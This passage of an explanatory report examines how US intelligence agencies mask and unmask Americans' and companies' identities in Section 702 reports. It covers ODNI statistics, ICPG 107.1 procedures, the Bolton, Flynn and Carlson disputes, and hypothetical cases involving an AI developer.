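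Richards writes that NSA rules let analysts ask for approval to disclose a US person's identity "by name, title, or context". The agency therefore seems to accept that a description can reveal an identity just as a name can. An analyst who cannot explain message 1 without making Company A recognisable should seek the same approval as for printing its name.

It is hard for outsiders to judge how well the NSA handles such cases. Richards concluded that the agency had masked identities appropriately in the reports her office reviewed. But her office is part of the NSA, and its review covered a single month in 2017 and did not discuss technology companies. The Justice Department and ODNI also check reports containing US person information from Section 702, but they have not published a count of reports in which readers could identify a masked company from context.

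### How many reports mask or name US persons

ODNI publishes yearly counts of the NSA's Section 702 reports that contain at least one US person's identity, masked or openly named. The last row of this table is calculated from ODNI's figures.

| NSA reports containing US person identities | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All such reports | 4,028 | 3,944 | 4,043 |
| With a masked identity | 3,099 | 2,807 | 2,423 |
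| With an openly named identity | 1,243 | 1,531 | 2,000 |
| With both | 314 | 394 | 380 |

The masked and openly named rows add up to more than the total because one report can contain both masked and named identities. For example, if the officials in message 1 also discussed a visit by the US commerce secretary, the NSA might name the secretary and mask Company A. ODNI would then count the report in both rows.

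The total number of reports has barely changed, but the number with an openly named identity rose by about 61 percent in two years, from 31 percent of the total to 49 percent. The number with a masked identity fell by about 22 percent. ODNI does not explain the change. The NSA may have written more reports about hacking or other threats in which its readers needed names immediately, or it may have become more willing to name people and companies it could previously have masked.

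These figures count reports rather than identities, so they do not show that the NSA now names half of the Americans it reports on. A report on message 3 that named Company A and masked the other forty companies would add one to each row.

They also combine people and companies. Some of the openly named US persons are probably senior officials, whom foreign diplomats often discuss. The NSA's procedures give a senior executive branch official as the example of someone whose identity readers may need in order to understand the intelligence. The rise could therefore have little to do with companies, and ODNI publishes nothing that shows how many of the reports concern AI developers.

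When a report combines several sources, the NSA cannot readily tell which one a particular name came from. Some of the US persons in these counts may therefore have appeared only in messages the NSA collected under another authority, such as Executive Order 12333.

The counts also leave out most of the NSA's reporting. According to *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, a booklet that the intelligence agencies published before the law lapsed, 24 percent of the NSA's reports in 2025 contained Section 702 information. ODNI's table excludes the other 76 percent. If the NSA intercepted message 1 overseas under Executive Order 12333 and reported it without using any Section 702 material, the table would not count the report, whether it named Company A or masked it.

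## Unmasking: who may ask for the name and how often it is given

A reader who wants to know which company the phrase "a named U.S. company" refers to has to ask the agency that issued the report. If the agency agrees, it gives the name to that reader and leaves the report masked for everyone else.

In January 2018, during a political dispute over unmasking, Trump's *Memorandum on Procedures for Responding to Requests for Identities* (2018) gave the Director of National Intelligence 30 days to publish a policy on such requests. Two days later, ODNI published *Requests for Identities of U.S. Persons in Disseminated Intelligence Reports*, which officials call Intelligence Community Policy Guidance (ICPG) 107.1.

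ICPG 107.1 requires all 18 intelligence agencies to follow the same steps for handling requests for names, whichever legal authority they used to collect the information, such as Section 702 or Executive Order 12333. The minimization procedures still determine whether an agency may release a name. The usual test is whether the reader needs the name to understand the intelligence or assess its importance.

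There is no public sign that ODNI amended the guidance in 2025 or 2026. ODNI described the same requirements in April 2026, and its web page *Intelligence Community Policy Guidance* still listed the document in mid-2026. The page also carried a notice that intelligence policies were "currently under review for compliance with Executive direction", so changes may follow.

### One request from start to finish

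Suppose the NSA issues a masked report on message 1. According to the report, two officials at a foreign science ministry expect a named U.S. company's unreleased model to outperform their country's best. They plan to rent access to it through a reseller in another country before Washington can restrict its export. An export-control official at the US Commerce Department reads the report and wants to know the company's name.

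Any part of the US government may ask for the name, and so may state, local, tribal and territorial governments. According to Richards, the requester must also have the right security clearance, which rules out most state and local officials. Private companies cannot ask, so Company A could not use this procedure to find out whether it was the company in the report.

Under NSA's *Handling of Requests for Release of U.S. Identities* (2019), the agency's own version of the rules, an office called Information Sharing and Collaboration writes down four things:

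- the name or title of the person asking
- the serial number of the report
- the name or title of each person who will receive the identity
- a "fact-based justification" of why each of those people needs it for their duties

If the Commerce official wants a department lawyer to have the name too, the request must explain why the lawyer needs it. This stops one person with a good reason from obtaining a name for a whole office. But because a request can identify a recipient by title alone, an auditor might later have to find out who held the post on the day of the request.

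The NSA's director, or someone the director has authorised in writing, decides whether to unmask an identity. Richards said in 2017 that no more than 20 people, in 12 positions, had this power. Which of them could approve a request depended on whose identity was requested and on the circumstances.

Sometimes the agency that issued the report did not collect the information. If the CIA quoted the NSA's intercept in its own report on foreign AI policy, the Commerce official would ask the CIA for the name, and the CIA would need the NSA's agreement before releasing it. Other agencies follow similar steps. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) records each request on a standard template, and its director or a person the director has designated in writing makes the decision.

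If the NSA approves the request, it gives Company A's name only to the people listed in the request. If the official later wants a colleague to have the name too, that counts as a new request. ODNI's *Protecting U.S. Person Identities in Disseminations under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (2017) explains that FISA allows recipients to use or disclose a name that came from Section 702 only for lawful purposes and in line with the minimization procedures.

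ICPG 107.1 requires agencies to keep records of each request, including who approved or denied it, for at least five years. The NSA treats them as permanent records. At the time of ODNI's 2017 review, the Justice Department was checking every NSA report that the agency had identified as containing US person information from Section 702. Its lawyers also looked for signs of reverse targeting, which unmasking records could help them find. If reports on one foreign investor repeatedly led to requests for Company A's name, a reviewer would have reason to ask whether the agency was really interested in Company A.

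An agency can release names faster when lives are in danger, when an urgent need involves significant risks to important US interests, or when delay could harm intelligence work. Suppose the hackers in message 3 plan to use their stolen logins that night. An FBI agent could explain the need by telephone, and an authorised NSA official could release the names immediately. The FBI would then have five business days to supply the usual written details. ICPG 107.1 sets no penalty for missing that deadline, and the agent will already know the names if the written reasons turn out to be weak.

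The procedure covers only requests from outside the agency. CIA's *Central Intelligence Agency Implementation of Intelligence Community Policy Guidance 107.1* describes them as "external requests", and the NSA's policy likewise excludes NSA staff. An NSA analyst who can open message 1 already knows it is about Company A, so has no need to unmask the name. The procedure also does not apply if Company A has consented to the release of its name, or if the original report named it.

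### Two requests for the same name

The NSA should approve the Commerce official's request. The official could write that the report describes a plan to get around export restrictions, that deciding on those restrictions is part of the official's job, and that no one can tell which model or resellers are involved without the company's name. These reasons are specific and concern the foreign officials' plan, and the Commerce Department could act on the answer.

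Now suppose a White House adviser on AI reads the same report a week before meeting the heads of several AI companies. The adviser asks for the name to find out which company is ahead. The request relates somewhat to the adviser's duties, but the adviser already understands what the foreign officials think and plan to do. The name would mainly reveal something about Company A's competitive position. The NSA should deny the request, and the adviser can ask the companies about their progress at the meeting.

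The adviser could try again, arguing that the name is necessary to assess the importance of the intelligence because the officials may be discussing either a leading developer or a small start-up. This request is harder to refuse. The NSA could perhaps meet the stated need by confirming that the company is a major developer, but there are so few major developers that even this might reveal the name.

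The adviser's motive is the same in both requests. An experienced requester who is merely curious can write a justification that fits the rules, and the approver mostly has to rely on that justification. But the adviser has to attach a name or title to it and knows that the NSA will keep it, which probably discourages some bad requests.

There is no publicly known case in which an agency approved or denied a request for the name of an AI company.

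### Transition teams, members of Congress and companies

ICPG 107.1 adds safeguards for the period between a presidential election and the inauguration, when officials of an outgoing administration might ask for the names of people about to replace them. Under the NSA's version, requesters must state in writing whether they know or believe that an identity belongs to a member of the president-elect's or vice president-elect's transition team. The NSA official who decides the request must make a similar statement, based on what is apparent from the report itself.

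If either of them answers yes, the NSA's general counsel or the principal deputy must also agree to the release. The director then has 14 days to notify the chairs and senior minority members of the congressional intelligence committees, with allowance for protecting exceptionally sensitive sources. These rules last applied from the November 2024 election until 20 January 2025 and will next apply in November 2028.

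Members of Congress and their staff have separate protection at all times. It dates from a 1992 letter by Robert Gates, then the director of central intelligence, and ODNI made it part of formal policy in January 2017. Unless an exception applies, an agency needs ODNI's approval before it sends other parts of the executive branch a report that identifies a member or staffer. ODNI considers each case separately, and detailed rules cover when to tell Congress.

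Companies have no comparable protection in ICPG 107.1 or the NSA's policy. An approver can release Company A's name without the general counsel's agreement and without telling Congress, and nobody has to tell Company A.

The rules for transition teams could protect a company indirectly, but not reliably. Suppose Company A's chief executive joins a president-elect's transition team to advise on AI. A request for the executive's name would require the extra approval, but a request for the company's name would not if the rule is read literally, because it covers only the identity of "an individual who is a member of the transition team". Yet a reader who learned that the report was about Company A's chief executive could easily identify the person. The general counsel should therefore treat the two requests alike, although the wording does not require it.

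Giving every company the same protection would slow down urgent warnings, because some reports contain the identities of thousands of hacking victims and a lawyer would have to review each one. But an agency could require that review only when the company is not a potential victim. A lawyer would then review the White House adviser's request but not an FBI request for the companies in message 3.

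### Requests to all agencies

Every intelligence agency began counting unmasking requests on 1 January 2019, so ODNI's *Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Authorities* for 2019 contains the first total. The table compares that total with those for the three most recent years and leaves out 2020 to 2022. The percentages are calculated from ODNI's figures.

| Unmasking requests to all agencies | 2019 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
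|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 7,724 | 10,693 | 12,613 | 14,174 |
| Approved in whole or part | 6,845 | 9,757 | 11,796 | 13,380 |
| Denied in full | 349 | 290 | 300 | 239 |
| Withdrawn in full | 270 | 215 | 333 | 381 |
| Still pending | 260 | 431 | 184 | 174 |
| Share approved | 88.6% | 91.2% | 93.5% | 94.4% |
| Share denied | 4.5% | 2.7% | 2.4% | 1.7% |

The 2025 figures omit one agency, which ODNI does not name. ODNI plans to add the missing numbers in its next report, so the final total will probably be higher. It has also revised the 2024 figures since first publishing them. Small year-to-year changes may therefore not mean much, but agencies received at least 84 percent more requests in 2025 than in 2019.

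ODNI does not explain the increase in unmasking requests. Between 2023 and 2025, requests to all agencies rose by about a third while the number of NSA reports under Section 702 with a masked identity fell, so the increase does not seem to come from a rise in those reports. Recipients may be asking for identities in a larger share of the reports they receive. The request totals also cover reports based on other collection and reports from other agencies, so the growth could also come from those.

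How often readers need to ask for a name also depends on how each agency writes its reports. According to ODNI's 2017 review, the CIA often leaves US persons out of its broad reports for policymakers, and may name them in narrower reports for the few people directly dealing with a threat. In either case, the report contains no masked name for a reader to ask about. The NSA masks many names that the law would let it include, so it probably receives more requests than an agency that follows the CIA's practice.

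One request can cover several identities and reports. ODNI ignores exact duplicates from the same requester, but counts a request as new if the requester changes anything, including the list of recipients. If the Commerce official asked for Company A's name and later asked to add a colleague as a recipient, ODNI would count two requests.

ICPG 107.1 requires each agency to tell the congressional intelligence committees how many requests it received from each requesting body, and how many of those it approved and denied. Congress can therefore find out how often the White House or the Commerce Department asked for names. The public sees only the overall totals.

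### Identities unmasked by the NSA

A separate count covers the US person identities that the NSA released from its Section 702 reports after another agency asked for them. This count goes back further than the count of requests because Congress already required the NSA to report it in classified form, and the NSA later declassified the totals. The table again omits 2020 to 2022.

| Period | Identities the NSA unmasked from Section 702 reports |
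|---|---|
| September 2015 to August 2016 | 9,217 |
| 2017 | 9,529 |
| 2018 | 16,721 |
| 2019 | 10,012 |
| 2023 | 31,330 |
| 2024 | 12,873 |
| 2025 | 24,487 |

Officials have linked the notable increases in 2018, 2023 and 2025 to foreign hacking. ODNI traces the last two to the reports on critical infrastructure, one in each year. In 2018 the total rose by 75 percent, which Kingston and Ferran (2019), in *NSA 'unmasking' of US identities picked up through FISA spikes, report says*, described as nearly doubling. According to CyberScoop's *NSA unmasked more U.S. entities caught in foreign cyber-espionage efforts last year*, an ODNI official attributed that increase to work on identifying American victims of foreign espionage.

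If the NSA would otherwise have unmasked about as many identities in 2023 and 2025 as it did in 2024, the 2023 infrastructure report accounted for roughly 18,000 unmasked identities and the 2025 infrastructure report for roughly 12,000. Each report would then have produced more than, or nearly as many as, all the NSA's other Section 702 reports that year.

Unmasking has grown modestly outside the unusual years. The NSA unmasked about 40 percent more identities in 2024 than in the twelve months to August 2016. Over roughly the same period, the number of Section 702 targets nearly tripled from 106,469, so unmasking grew much more slowly than collection. One possible reason is that the NSA now names more US persons in the original report, which would give readers less need to ask for names.

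### Why the two counts cannot be combined

The 2025 count of 24,487 identities covers only the NSA's Section 702 reports, whereas the count of 13,380 approved requests covers every agency and every kind of collection. Dividing the first by the second therefore does not show how many names a typical request produced.

They also give different totals for the same event. If the FBI asks for the names of all forty-one companies in a masked report on message 3, that counts as one request and at least forty-one identities. If ten officials at different departments each ask for Company A's name in the report on message 1, that counts as ten requests about one company.

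The published counts of requests and of unmasked identities have moved in opposite directions, so a change in one does not reliably indicate a change in the other. Between 2023 and 2024, requests to all agencies rose by 18 percent while the identities the NSA unmasked fell by 59 percent. The next year both rose, requests by 12 percent and identities by 90 percent.

Commentators have confused the number of unmasking requests with the number of identities unmasked. Techdirt's *Latest ODNI Transparency Report Shows Steep Spike In Unmasking Requests* describes the 2018 increase in its headline as one in requests, but it was an increase in identities. No total for requests to all agencies existed until the following year. The mistake is understandable, because ODNI's *Statistical Transparency Report* for 2018 at one point describes the NSA's count as "the number of approved unmasking requests".

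Neither count shows how many companies agencies unmasked. The count of requests does not distinguish companies from people. The count of identities includes corporations and associations, along with individuals' names and titles, email addresses, telephone numbers and US internet addresses. According to ODNI, each identifier counts separately when a report lists many intended victims. If a report on message 3 contained 300 email addresses at Company A, the NSA could add 300 to its total by unmasking them, although only one company was involved.

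This matters most for the two unusual reports. A list of hackers' targets may consist largely of internet addresses, and a single electricity company can have hundreds of them. The roughly 18,000 identities from the 2023 report could belong to far fewer organisations, and there is no public information on whether any of those organisations was an AI developer.

The government could probably publish separate totals for individuals, companies and technical identifiers, which would show how often unmasking affects companies without revealing which ones. In its reports for 2015 and 2016, ODNI counted only the names and titles of individuals that the NSA had unmasked, leaving out companies and identifiers such as email addresses. ODNI later replaced this count with the single total that the NSA gives Congress. The new figure is more complete, but it no longer separates individuals from companies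 and identifiers, which the NSA had evidently been able to do.

### What the approval rate shows

Agencies denied only 239 requests in full in 2025 and approved about 98 percent of those that were not withdrawn or still pending. This approval rate could mean that agencies approve requests without proper review, or that trained officials with security clearances know the rules and seldom ask for names they should not have.

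The trend gives the sceptic some support. Agencies received nearly twice as many requests in 2025 as in 2019 but denied 110 fewer. At the 2019 denial rate, they would have denied about 640 in 2025. The rate fell because either the requests improved or the agencies became more lenient.

ODNI's definition of approval also makes the approval rate look higher, because a request counts as approved even if the agency grants only part of it. Suppose the White House adviser asks for the names of Company A, its engineer and two of its investors, and the NSA releases only one investor's name. The request would still count as approved in the published figures. The share of identities refused, which no agency publishes, could therefore be higher than 1.7 percent.

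Withdrawals may conceal some refusals too. An approver who finds a justification inadequate can ask for more information, and the requester may then give up. Withdrawn requests rose from 270 in 2019 to 381 in 2025. Adding them to the denials gives 619 unsuccessful requests in 2019 and 620 in 2025. As a share of all requests, however, this total fell from 8 percent to 4.4 percent, so the downward trend remains even if every withdrawal is counted as a refusal. Some requesters may also have withdrawn for unrelated reasons, such as finding the name elsewhere.

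The defender's best evidence is that readers often do not ask for the name. Richards found that they had requested identities from fewer than half of the intelligence reports in her review. Officials who ask only when they have a strong reason should have most of their requests approved.

The NSA often masks names it could lawfully have printed, so it should approve a high share of requests from readers who need those names. For example, an FBI agent who asks for the names of hacking victims is almost certain to meet the legal test, and a careful reviewer would approve nearly every such request.

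The workload leaves approvers time to read a short justification for each request. Even if every request to every agency in 2025 had gone to the NSA, 20 approvers would each have had to decide about three per working day. They would not have time, however, to examine thousands of identities one by one when a request concerns a long list of victims.

But a high approval rate is not evidence that reviewers are careful. Richards concluded that the NSA's way of releasing identities "appeared reasonable" and found no sign of intentional violations. She also found that the agency had not always kept the basis for an approval in one place, and her team had to ask specialists why it had approved some requests. Her review predates ICPG 107.1, whose stricter record-keeping may have fixed the problem. Requests were also probably much less common then than now.

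The average approval rate could be misleading for Company A even if most approvals were correct. Suppose that 95 of every 100 requests concern hacking victims, spies or terrorists and easily meet the test, and that the other five come from officials curious about a company's business. An agency that mistakenly approved those five would have an approval rate of 100 percent, and one that refused them would have a rate of 95 percent. The published rates would differ by only five points, but Company A's secrets would be much safer with the second agency.

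The figures that Congress receives could help to settle the argument. If the approval rate is high because requesters are trained, officials who ask often, such as FBI counterintelligence staff, should succeed more often than those who seldom ask. If agencies approve almost anything, the rate should be about the same for everyone. But the FBI may also have stronger cases, so reviewers would need to read a sample of the justifications too. They could select requests for the names of companies that were not potential victims and check whether the stated reasons would have convinced an approver who did not know that a senior official was asking.

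## The dispute over misuse of unmasking

Critics have accused US officials of misusing unmasking in three prominent cases, involving John Bolton in 2005, Michael Flynn in 2016 and 2017, and Tucker Carlson in 2021. All three concern individuals, but they show how an official could misuse a company's name and how hard that misuse would be to prove.

People often confuse unmasking with leaking, which means giving secret information to someone with no right to it, such as a journalist. If the information comes from intercepted communications, leaking it is a crime under 18 U.S.C. 798. An official can lawfully obtain a masked name and then leak it, but can also leak a name that was never masked.

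### John Bolton's requests

In 2005 President George W. Bush nominated Bolton, a senior State Department official responsible for arms control, as ambassador to the United Nations. Senators learned that Bolton had asked the NSA to reveal masked names. His opponents were already accusing him of trying to remove intelligence analysts who disagreed with him. In a speech reproduced in Vote Smart's *Executive Session*, one senator linked the requests to Bolton's "intramural fights" over foreign policy.

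Bolton had asked for 19 identities in ten NSA reports. The State Department's intelligence bureau forwarded each request with the same standard reason, that he needed the name to understand or assess the intelligence. Pat Roberts and Jay Rockefeller, the Republican chairman and Democratic vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, read the ten reports, but the NSA did not show them the names. They could judge whether a name would have helped a reader, but not whether it belonged to one of Bolton's rivals.

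Roberts found nothing improper in the requests. According to his letter, quoted in the Congressional Record's *Nomination of John Robert Bolton* (2005), the officials who had processed them had no concerns either, and a former NSA director called them routine. The bureau had sent 489 other requests since May 2001, so Bolton's made up about 2 percent of the total.

Rockefeller also found no evidence that the requests were improper, but he was troubled by what Bolton did with one of the names, according to his letter in The Washington Note's *Rockefeller Reports on NSA Intercepts to Biden and Lugar* (2005). Bolton's acting chief of staff had told the committee that Bolton used the name to find a State Department colleague mentioned in a report and congratulate him. The NSA had sent the name with an instruction to take no further action without its approval, and it confirmed to Rockefeller that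 the instruction prohibited sharing the name with anyone the agency had not authorised.

If the chief of staff was right, Bolton made a valid request and told nobody outside the government, but still used the name for a purpose the NSA had not approved. Checking requests more strictly would not have prevented this.

Senator Christopher Dodd wanted the administration to check 36 names, drawn from the committee's hearings and interviews, against the 19 that Bolton had received. The administration refused, although it had checked seven names for Roberts within hours and told him that none matched, as Dodd complained in the Congressional Record (2005). Bush appointed Bolton that August while the Senate was in recess, with the dispute unresolved. There is no public sign that the case changed the rules, and officials were still using stock reasons for some requests eleven years later.

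### Michael Flynn and the Trump transition

Flynn, a retired general, was Donald Trump's choice for national security adviser. In December 2016, before Trump took office, Flynn spoke with the Russian ambassador, and on 12 January 2017 the press reported some of what they had discussed. Trump's allies in Congress alleged that officials had abused unmasking to leak the names of Flynn and others on the transition team. A House inquiry found no evidence of wrongdoing, according to The Record's *NSA review finds that Tucker Carlson’s communications were not targeted*.

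The dispute resumed in 2020, when the acting Director of National Intelligence declassified a list of officials who might have received Flynn's name. On 21 May Attorney General William Barr ordered John Bash, a US attorney in Texas, to review unmasking requests from the election and transition periods. Bash's report, *Requests for U.S. Person Identities in Intelligence Reports* (2020), gives the most detailed public account of how unmasking works for senior officials.

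Bash, two prosecutors, three FBI agents and an FBI analyst examined unmasking requests made between 1 March 2016 and 31 January 2017. The NSA, which had received most of the requests, gave them a record of every one. Bash picked out the requests that listed relevant senior officials, and some junior ones, as recipients. He obtained the written reasons for these requests and read every report that looked relevant. For each request, he asked whether the rules allowed it and whether it belonged to a suspicious pattern. The team found no relevant requests to the CIA or FBI.

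Bash also interviewed 20 government employees who had prepared briefings for senior officials or submitted the requests on their behalf. He read former officials' testimony to Congress, except testimony from closed sessions of the Senate Intelligence Committee, because the Justice Department could not obtain those transcripts.

Except in Flynn's case, Bash did not look at the names, because he wanted to judge each request by what the official knew when making it. He also left out reports that openly named people, names that officials saw inside the agency that had collected the information, and requests by the President. His findings therefore cover only one of the ways an official could learn a name.

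#### Who made the requests

Most of the relevant requests came from intelligence staff working on the President's Daily Brief. More than a hundred officials regularly received some version of it. The briefers started work around midnight and compiled a book of reports for each official to read that morning. Many of them routinely asked for every masked name in the book in case the official wanted to know it. They usually gave a stock reason, and the NSA often approved the request within minutes, while a junior FBI agent could wait months.

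An NSA official told Bash that this practice dated from at least 2008, so briefers did not invent it to expose Trump's associates. The practice also explained why Samantha Power, the ambassador to the United Nations, was listed as a recipient so often. Her staff had instructions to unmask every name in the reports they chose for her. Most of those reports had no apparent connection to the campaign or transition.

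Officials could in theory have used the practice to get names without asking for them, by telling briefers they liked reports about Trump's associates. Briefers told Bash this had not happened. He found no records showing which of the names officials had read.

#### What the reports contained

Bash found no pre-election request for the name of an apparent Trump campaign associate. Most of the election-related requests were for the names of cyberattack victims, including organisations. After the election, some requests concerned people who might have belonged to the transition team, but many of the reports only gave foreigners' opinions of these people or described plans to meet them.

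Bash identified only one transition-related request that a senior official had personally initiated. The intelligence report already described the unnamed person as a "senior" member of the transition team, and Bash could not see why the official also needed the name. He still did not conclude that the motive was political. The official had a clear interest in the subject and, Bash thought, had probably assumed that intelligence staff would refuse the request if it did not meet the test.

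The declassified list showed that the NSA authorised 39 officials to receive Flynn's name, in a total of 49 instances. These figures overstate the interest in Flynn, because one request could have several recipients and one report could prompt several requests. Intelligence staff preparing briefings made all but one of the requests that had a senior official as a recipient. The remaining request included a specific reason tied to the report. Staff had also requested the name for several other officials, including the deputy secretary of energy.

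The leak about Flynn's conversations with the Russian ambassador did not come from unmasking, because before Trump's inauguration the FBI had not issued any report on those conversations that masked Flynn's name. It had instead shared transcripts that named him. Bash did not investigate how the information reached the press, and BuzzFeed News' *Here’s The DOJ Report Finding That Obama Officials Didn’t Improperly Unmask Gen* notes that he does not say who shared or received the transcripts.

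#### No criminal investigation, but new rules

Bash found insufficient grounds for a criminal investigation of anyone involved. The stock reasons given in requests could give the impression that a senior official had personally asked for a name, but the staff who processed the requests knew how briefers worked, so he did not regard the requests as false documents. One former official's testimony to Congress differed from a briefer's memory, but Bash thought this was more likely a mistake than a lie, and the difference did not concern the motive for any request.

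In October 2020 CNN relayed a Washington Post report that Bash's investigation had ended without charges or a public report (*Washington Post*, 2020). The government later released his report with many passages blacked out, including the number of intelligence reports that mentioned Flynn.

Bash was nevertheless "troubled" by how easily political appointees could learn private information about a rival campaign or an incoming administration. Some of the names requested for briefings did not seem clearly necessary to him, and at least one report could have been politically damaging if the names had become public. He suggested that the intelligence agencies consider four safeguards for requests about campaign associates and transition officials:

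- central approval, for example by ODNI's general counsel and the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division
- notice of the disclosures to the next administration's first Senate-confirmed Director of National Intelligence and Attorney General, and notice to Congress for campaign associates as well as transition officials
- records that identify which requests appear to concern a campaign or transition
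- a stricter test, such as a "substantial" need for the name

He recognised that these rules could be awkward to apply. The agencies would have to decide who counts as a campaign associate, and keeping lists of such people could itself cause concern.

Two reforms had already followed the controversy. In March 2017 the director of the President's Daily Brief told staff to stop requesting names in advance, and from January 2018 ICPG 107.1 required a specific reason for each request. Bash thought the agencies should consider lifting the ban on advance requests, at least for reports unrelated to campaigns or transitions, because busy officials might otherwise wait a day for a name they needed. There is no public sign that ODNI adopted his proposals. The special rules in ICPG 107.1 still apply to transition teams but not to campaigns.

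### Tucker Carlson

In June 2021 Carlson, then a Fox News host, claimed that the NSA was monitoring his messages and planned to leak them to force his show off the air. He said a government whistleblower had told him this. The NSA replied that he had "never been an intelligence target". Axios later reported that Carlson had been in touch with Kremlin intermediaries about interviewing Vladimir Putin.

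The Record reported in July, citing two unnamed people, that the NSA had examined the matter and found that it had not targeted Carlson or intercepted his communications. Other people had mentioned him in their own communications, and his name was later unmasked for officials who had read the NSA's report. Fox News called the agency's original denial "wildly misleading".

If this account is correct, the denial was true but left out what mattered most to Carlson. Agencies can unmask people they have never targeted, even people whose own messages they have never collected. Company A would be in the same position if a reader of a report on message 1 asked for its name.

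In August the NSA's inspector general opened a review, according to its *Announcement of Review Related to Alleged NSA Targeting*. The review would cover the agency's collection and unmasking and whether "improper considerations" had influenced its actions, CyberScoop reported. The inspector general did not publish the findings, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sued to obtain them, according to the institute's *The NSA, Tucker Carlson, and Me*. There is no public sign that the case changed the unmasking rules.

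The public reporting does not show why anyone wanted Carlson's name. The FBI could have had a good reason. A former official suggested to The Record that agents might have warned Carlson that foreign adversaries were trying to use him in an influence operation, which they could hardly have done without knowing who he was.

### Whether the system invites misuse

Critics can argue that the system invites misuse even if nobody has proved a case of it. Many officials may ask for names, the test is loose, the agencies approve almost every request, and nobody tells the person named.

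Many officials can learn a name, as the 39 recipients on Flynn's list show, but they can ask only about people who already appear in a report. By that stage, analysts should have removed information about Americans that has no intelligence value, and an official cannot use an unmasking request to make them look for more. Bash therefore thought it would be "exceedingly difficult" to use unmasking systematically against political opponents. This is a good reply to fears of a large campaign of political spying, but it is less reassuring about an official who happens to read a report about a rival and sees an opportunity.

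Bash largely agreed with the critics that the test is loose. Senior officials have such wide duties that they can nearly always connect a report to their work. Because the NSA masks many names it could lawfully print, a request can meet the legal test even when the official has an improper hidden motive. The defenders' best answer is that officials must now give specific facts instead of a stock sentence. This makes careless requests harder, but a dishonest official can still give a factually accurate justification and conceal the motive.

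Agencies approved about 98 percent of the requests they decided in 2025. In the NSA's defense, each approval needs the agreement of two officials, one of them senior. Justice Department lawyers also check a random sample of the names that agencies release from FISA material, and by 2020 they had not found a significant number of intentional violations. But the December 2016 request shows a weakness that these checks may miss. If Bash was right, the requesting official relied on intelligence staff to refuse an improper request. Those staff rely heavily on the stated reasons, so a request can succeed without anyone asking whether the name is necessary.

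Secrecy makes all of these problems harder to detect. During the Bolton dispute, Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists told the Los Angeles Times that if officials were abusing the system, "there might be no way to find out about it" (*Experts Call Spy Agency Practice an Eye-Opener*). The government has a good reason not to notify everyone it unmasks, since a notice could reveal whose communications it can intercept. Inspectors and congressional committees are supposed to check on behalf of people who cannot complain, but they can seldom tell from what an official wrote what the official intended. Bash thought a single improper request would be difficult to detect unless the official then misused the name, such as by leaking it.

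The same difficulty limits Bash's conclusions. He read enough reports and interviewed enough staff to conclude that an organised effort against Trump's team was very unlikely, but he could not be nearly as sure about the motive for any one request. The critics have a good case for tighter safeguards, but they have not shown that officials abused unmasking in 2016.

### A company in conflict with the government

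None of the three controversies involved a claim that an agency had improperly unmasked a technology company. The nearest hint is the senator's statement, in the speech about Bolton, that the 19 identities were those of "Americans or American companies". Bash found that officials received the names of organisations in 2016, but the requests he describes were for the names of cyberattack victims. One purpose was to warn White House staff to be careful when emailing those organisations.

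The lack of a known case involving a technology company is weak evidence that none has occurred. Bolton's requests came to light because he needed Senate confirmation, Flynn's unmasking because the government declassified a list, and Carlson's because he somehow learned that the NSA had information about him. An AI company would need similar luck for its case to come to light, because even the yearly figures that agencies give Congress do not show whose names they released. Bash might not have noticed a request about a company either, because he was looking for reports related to the campaign and transition.

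Suppose Company A publicly refuses to let the military use its model for a certain purpose, and the White House threatens to cancel its federal contracts. The NSA intercepts a message in which the foreign investor tells his ministry that Company A will run out of money by autumn without those contracts. A White House aide reads a masked report and asks for the company's name, explaining that a foreign government could exploit a federal supplier's financial weakness.

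This is a sensible reason to ask, and the NSA might well approve the request. But the aide could also tell the government's negotiators that Company A is in no position to hold out. The approver would know only about the stated reason, and Company A would not know why the government had suddenly become less willing to compromise.

The critics' four points all apply to this case, some more strongly than to a politician. The Commerce, Defense, Energy and Treasury departments all have reasons to follow AI companies, so many officials could plausibly request unmasking. Their duties cover exports, purchasing, foreign investment and security, so they could easily connect a report to their work. Company A also lacks the extra safeguards that cover members of Congress and transition teams, and nobody has to tell it about a request.

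Misuse against a company would probably be harder to detect than misuse against a political figure. The usual fear in politics is a leak, which becomes public as soon as a newspaper prints it, whereas an official can use a company's secrets in a negotiation without telling anyone outside the government. But the government can often get the same information openly, for instance by requiring a supplier to disclose its finances, and officials then have less to gain from misusing an intelligence report.

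Existing rules may not cover such a dispute. Bash cites a rule that bars the NSA from giving the White House information about US persons in order to influence domestic politics. The rule would forbid sharing information to help a candidate, and it might also apply if the White House wanted to discredit Company A's lobbying on an AI bill. It does not clearly apply to a disagreement over a contract.

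In federal contracting, an official could treat Company A unfairly even without a bad motive. Suppose Company A and a rival bid to supply a model to the Defense Department, and a masked report states that foreign hackers have stolen files from a US AI developer. A purchasing official with the right clearance asks for the name, since the department needs to know whether a supplier is secure. The official learns that the victim is Company A and marks down its bid. But the rival may have suffered a worse theft by hackers whose messages the NSA did not intercept. Company A cannot point this out, because it does not know that the official has seen the report.

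The agencies could adapt Bash's proposals to such cases by requiring a second approval and a stricter test when the requester's office is negotiating with a company, investigating it or considering its bid. An exception for urgent warnings would keep the rule from delaying help to hacking victims. The requester may not know which company's name is masked, but could list the AI companies with which the office has a contract or dispute. The NSA approver, who knows the name, could then check for a match. This would be easier than listing everyone connected with a campaign, because government offices already know whom they are buying from or suing.

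Congress's intelligence committees could also check afterward whether any agency had given Company A's name to White House staff during the contract dispute. In 2005 the administration took only a few hours to make a similar check, comparing Roberts's seven names with those Bolton had received. If an agency had given out the name, the committees would still need to read the report and the stated reason for unmasking the name, and ask the negotiators what they had been told. Even if none had, an official could have learned the name from a report that printed it openly or guessed it from the description.

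## How a warning reaches the company that was targeted

When foreign hackers or spies target an American company, officials who learn its name through unmasking can warn it. But the intelligence report is classified, so they first have to write a warning the company is allowed to read. Suppose the NSA reports message 3, the hacking team's list of stolen logins, and masks the names of all forty-one companies.

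### From the masked report to the company

The FBI would normally warn the company. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board explains that the NSA focuses on overseas threats and passes information about American victims to the FBI, which can act on it in the United States. CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, also deals with companies, but it has no access to raw Section 702 messages and depends on reports.

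An FBI agent who receives the masked report asks the NSA for the forty-one names, and CISA staff could do the same. The FBI doesn't need to ask if the hackers are among the few targets whose raw messages it receives, because its staff can then read the list themselves.

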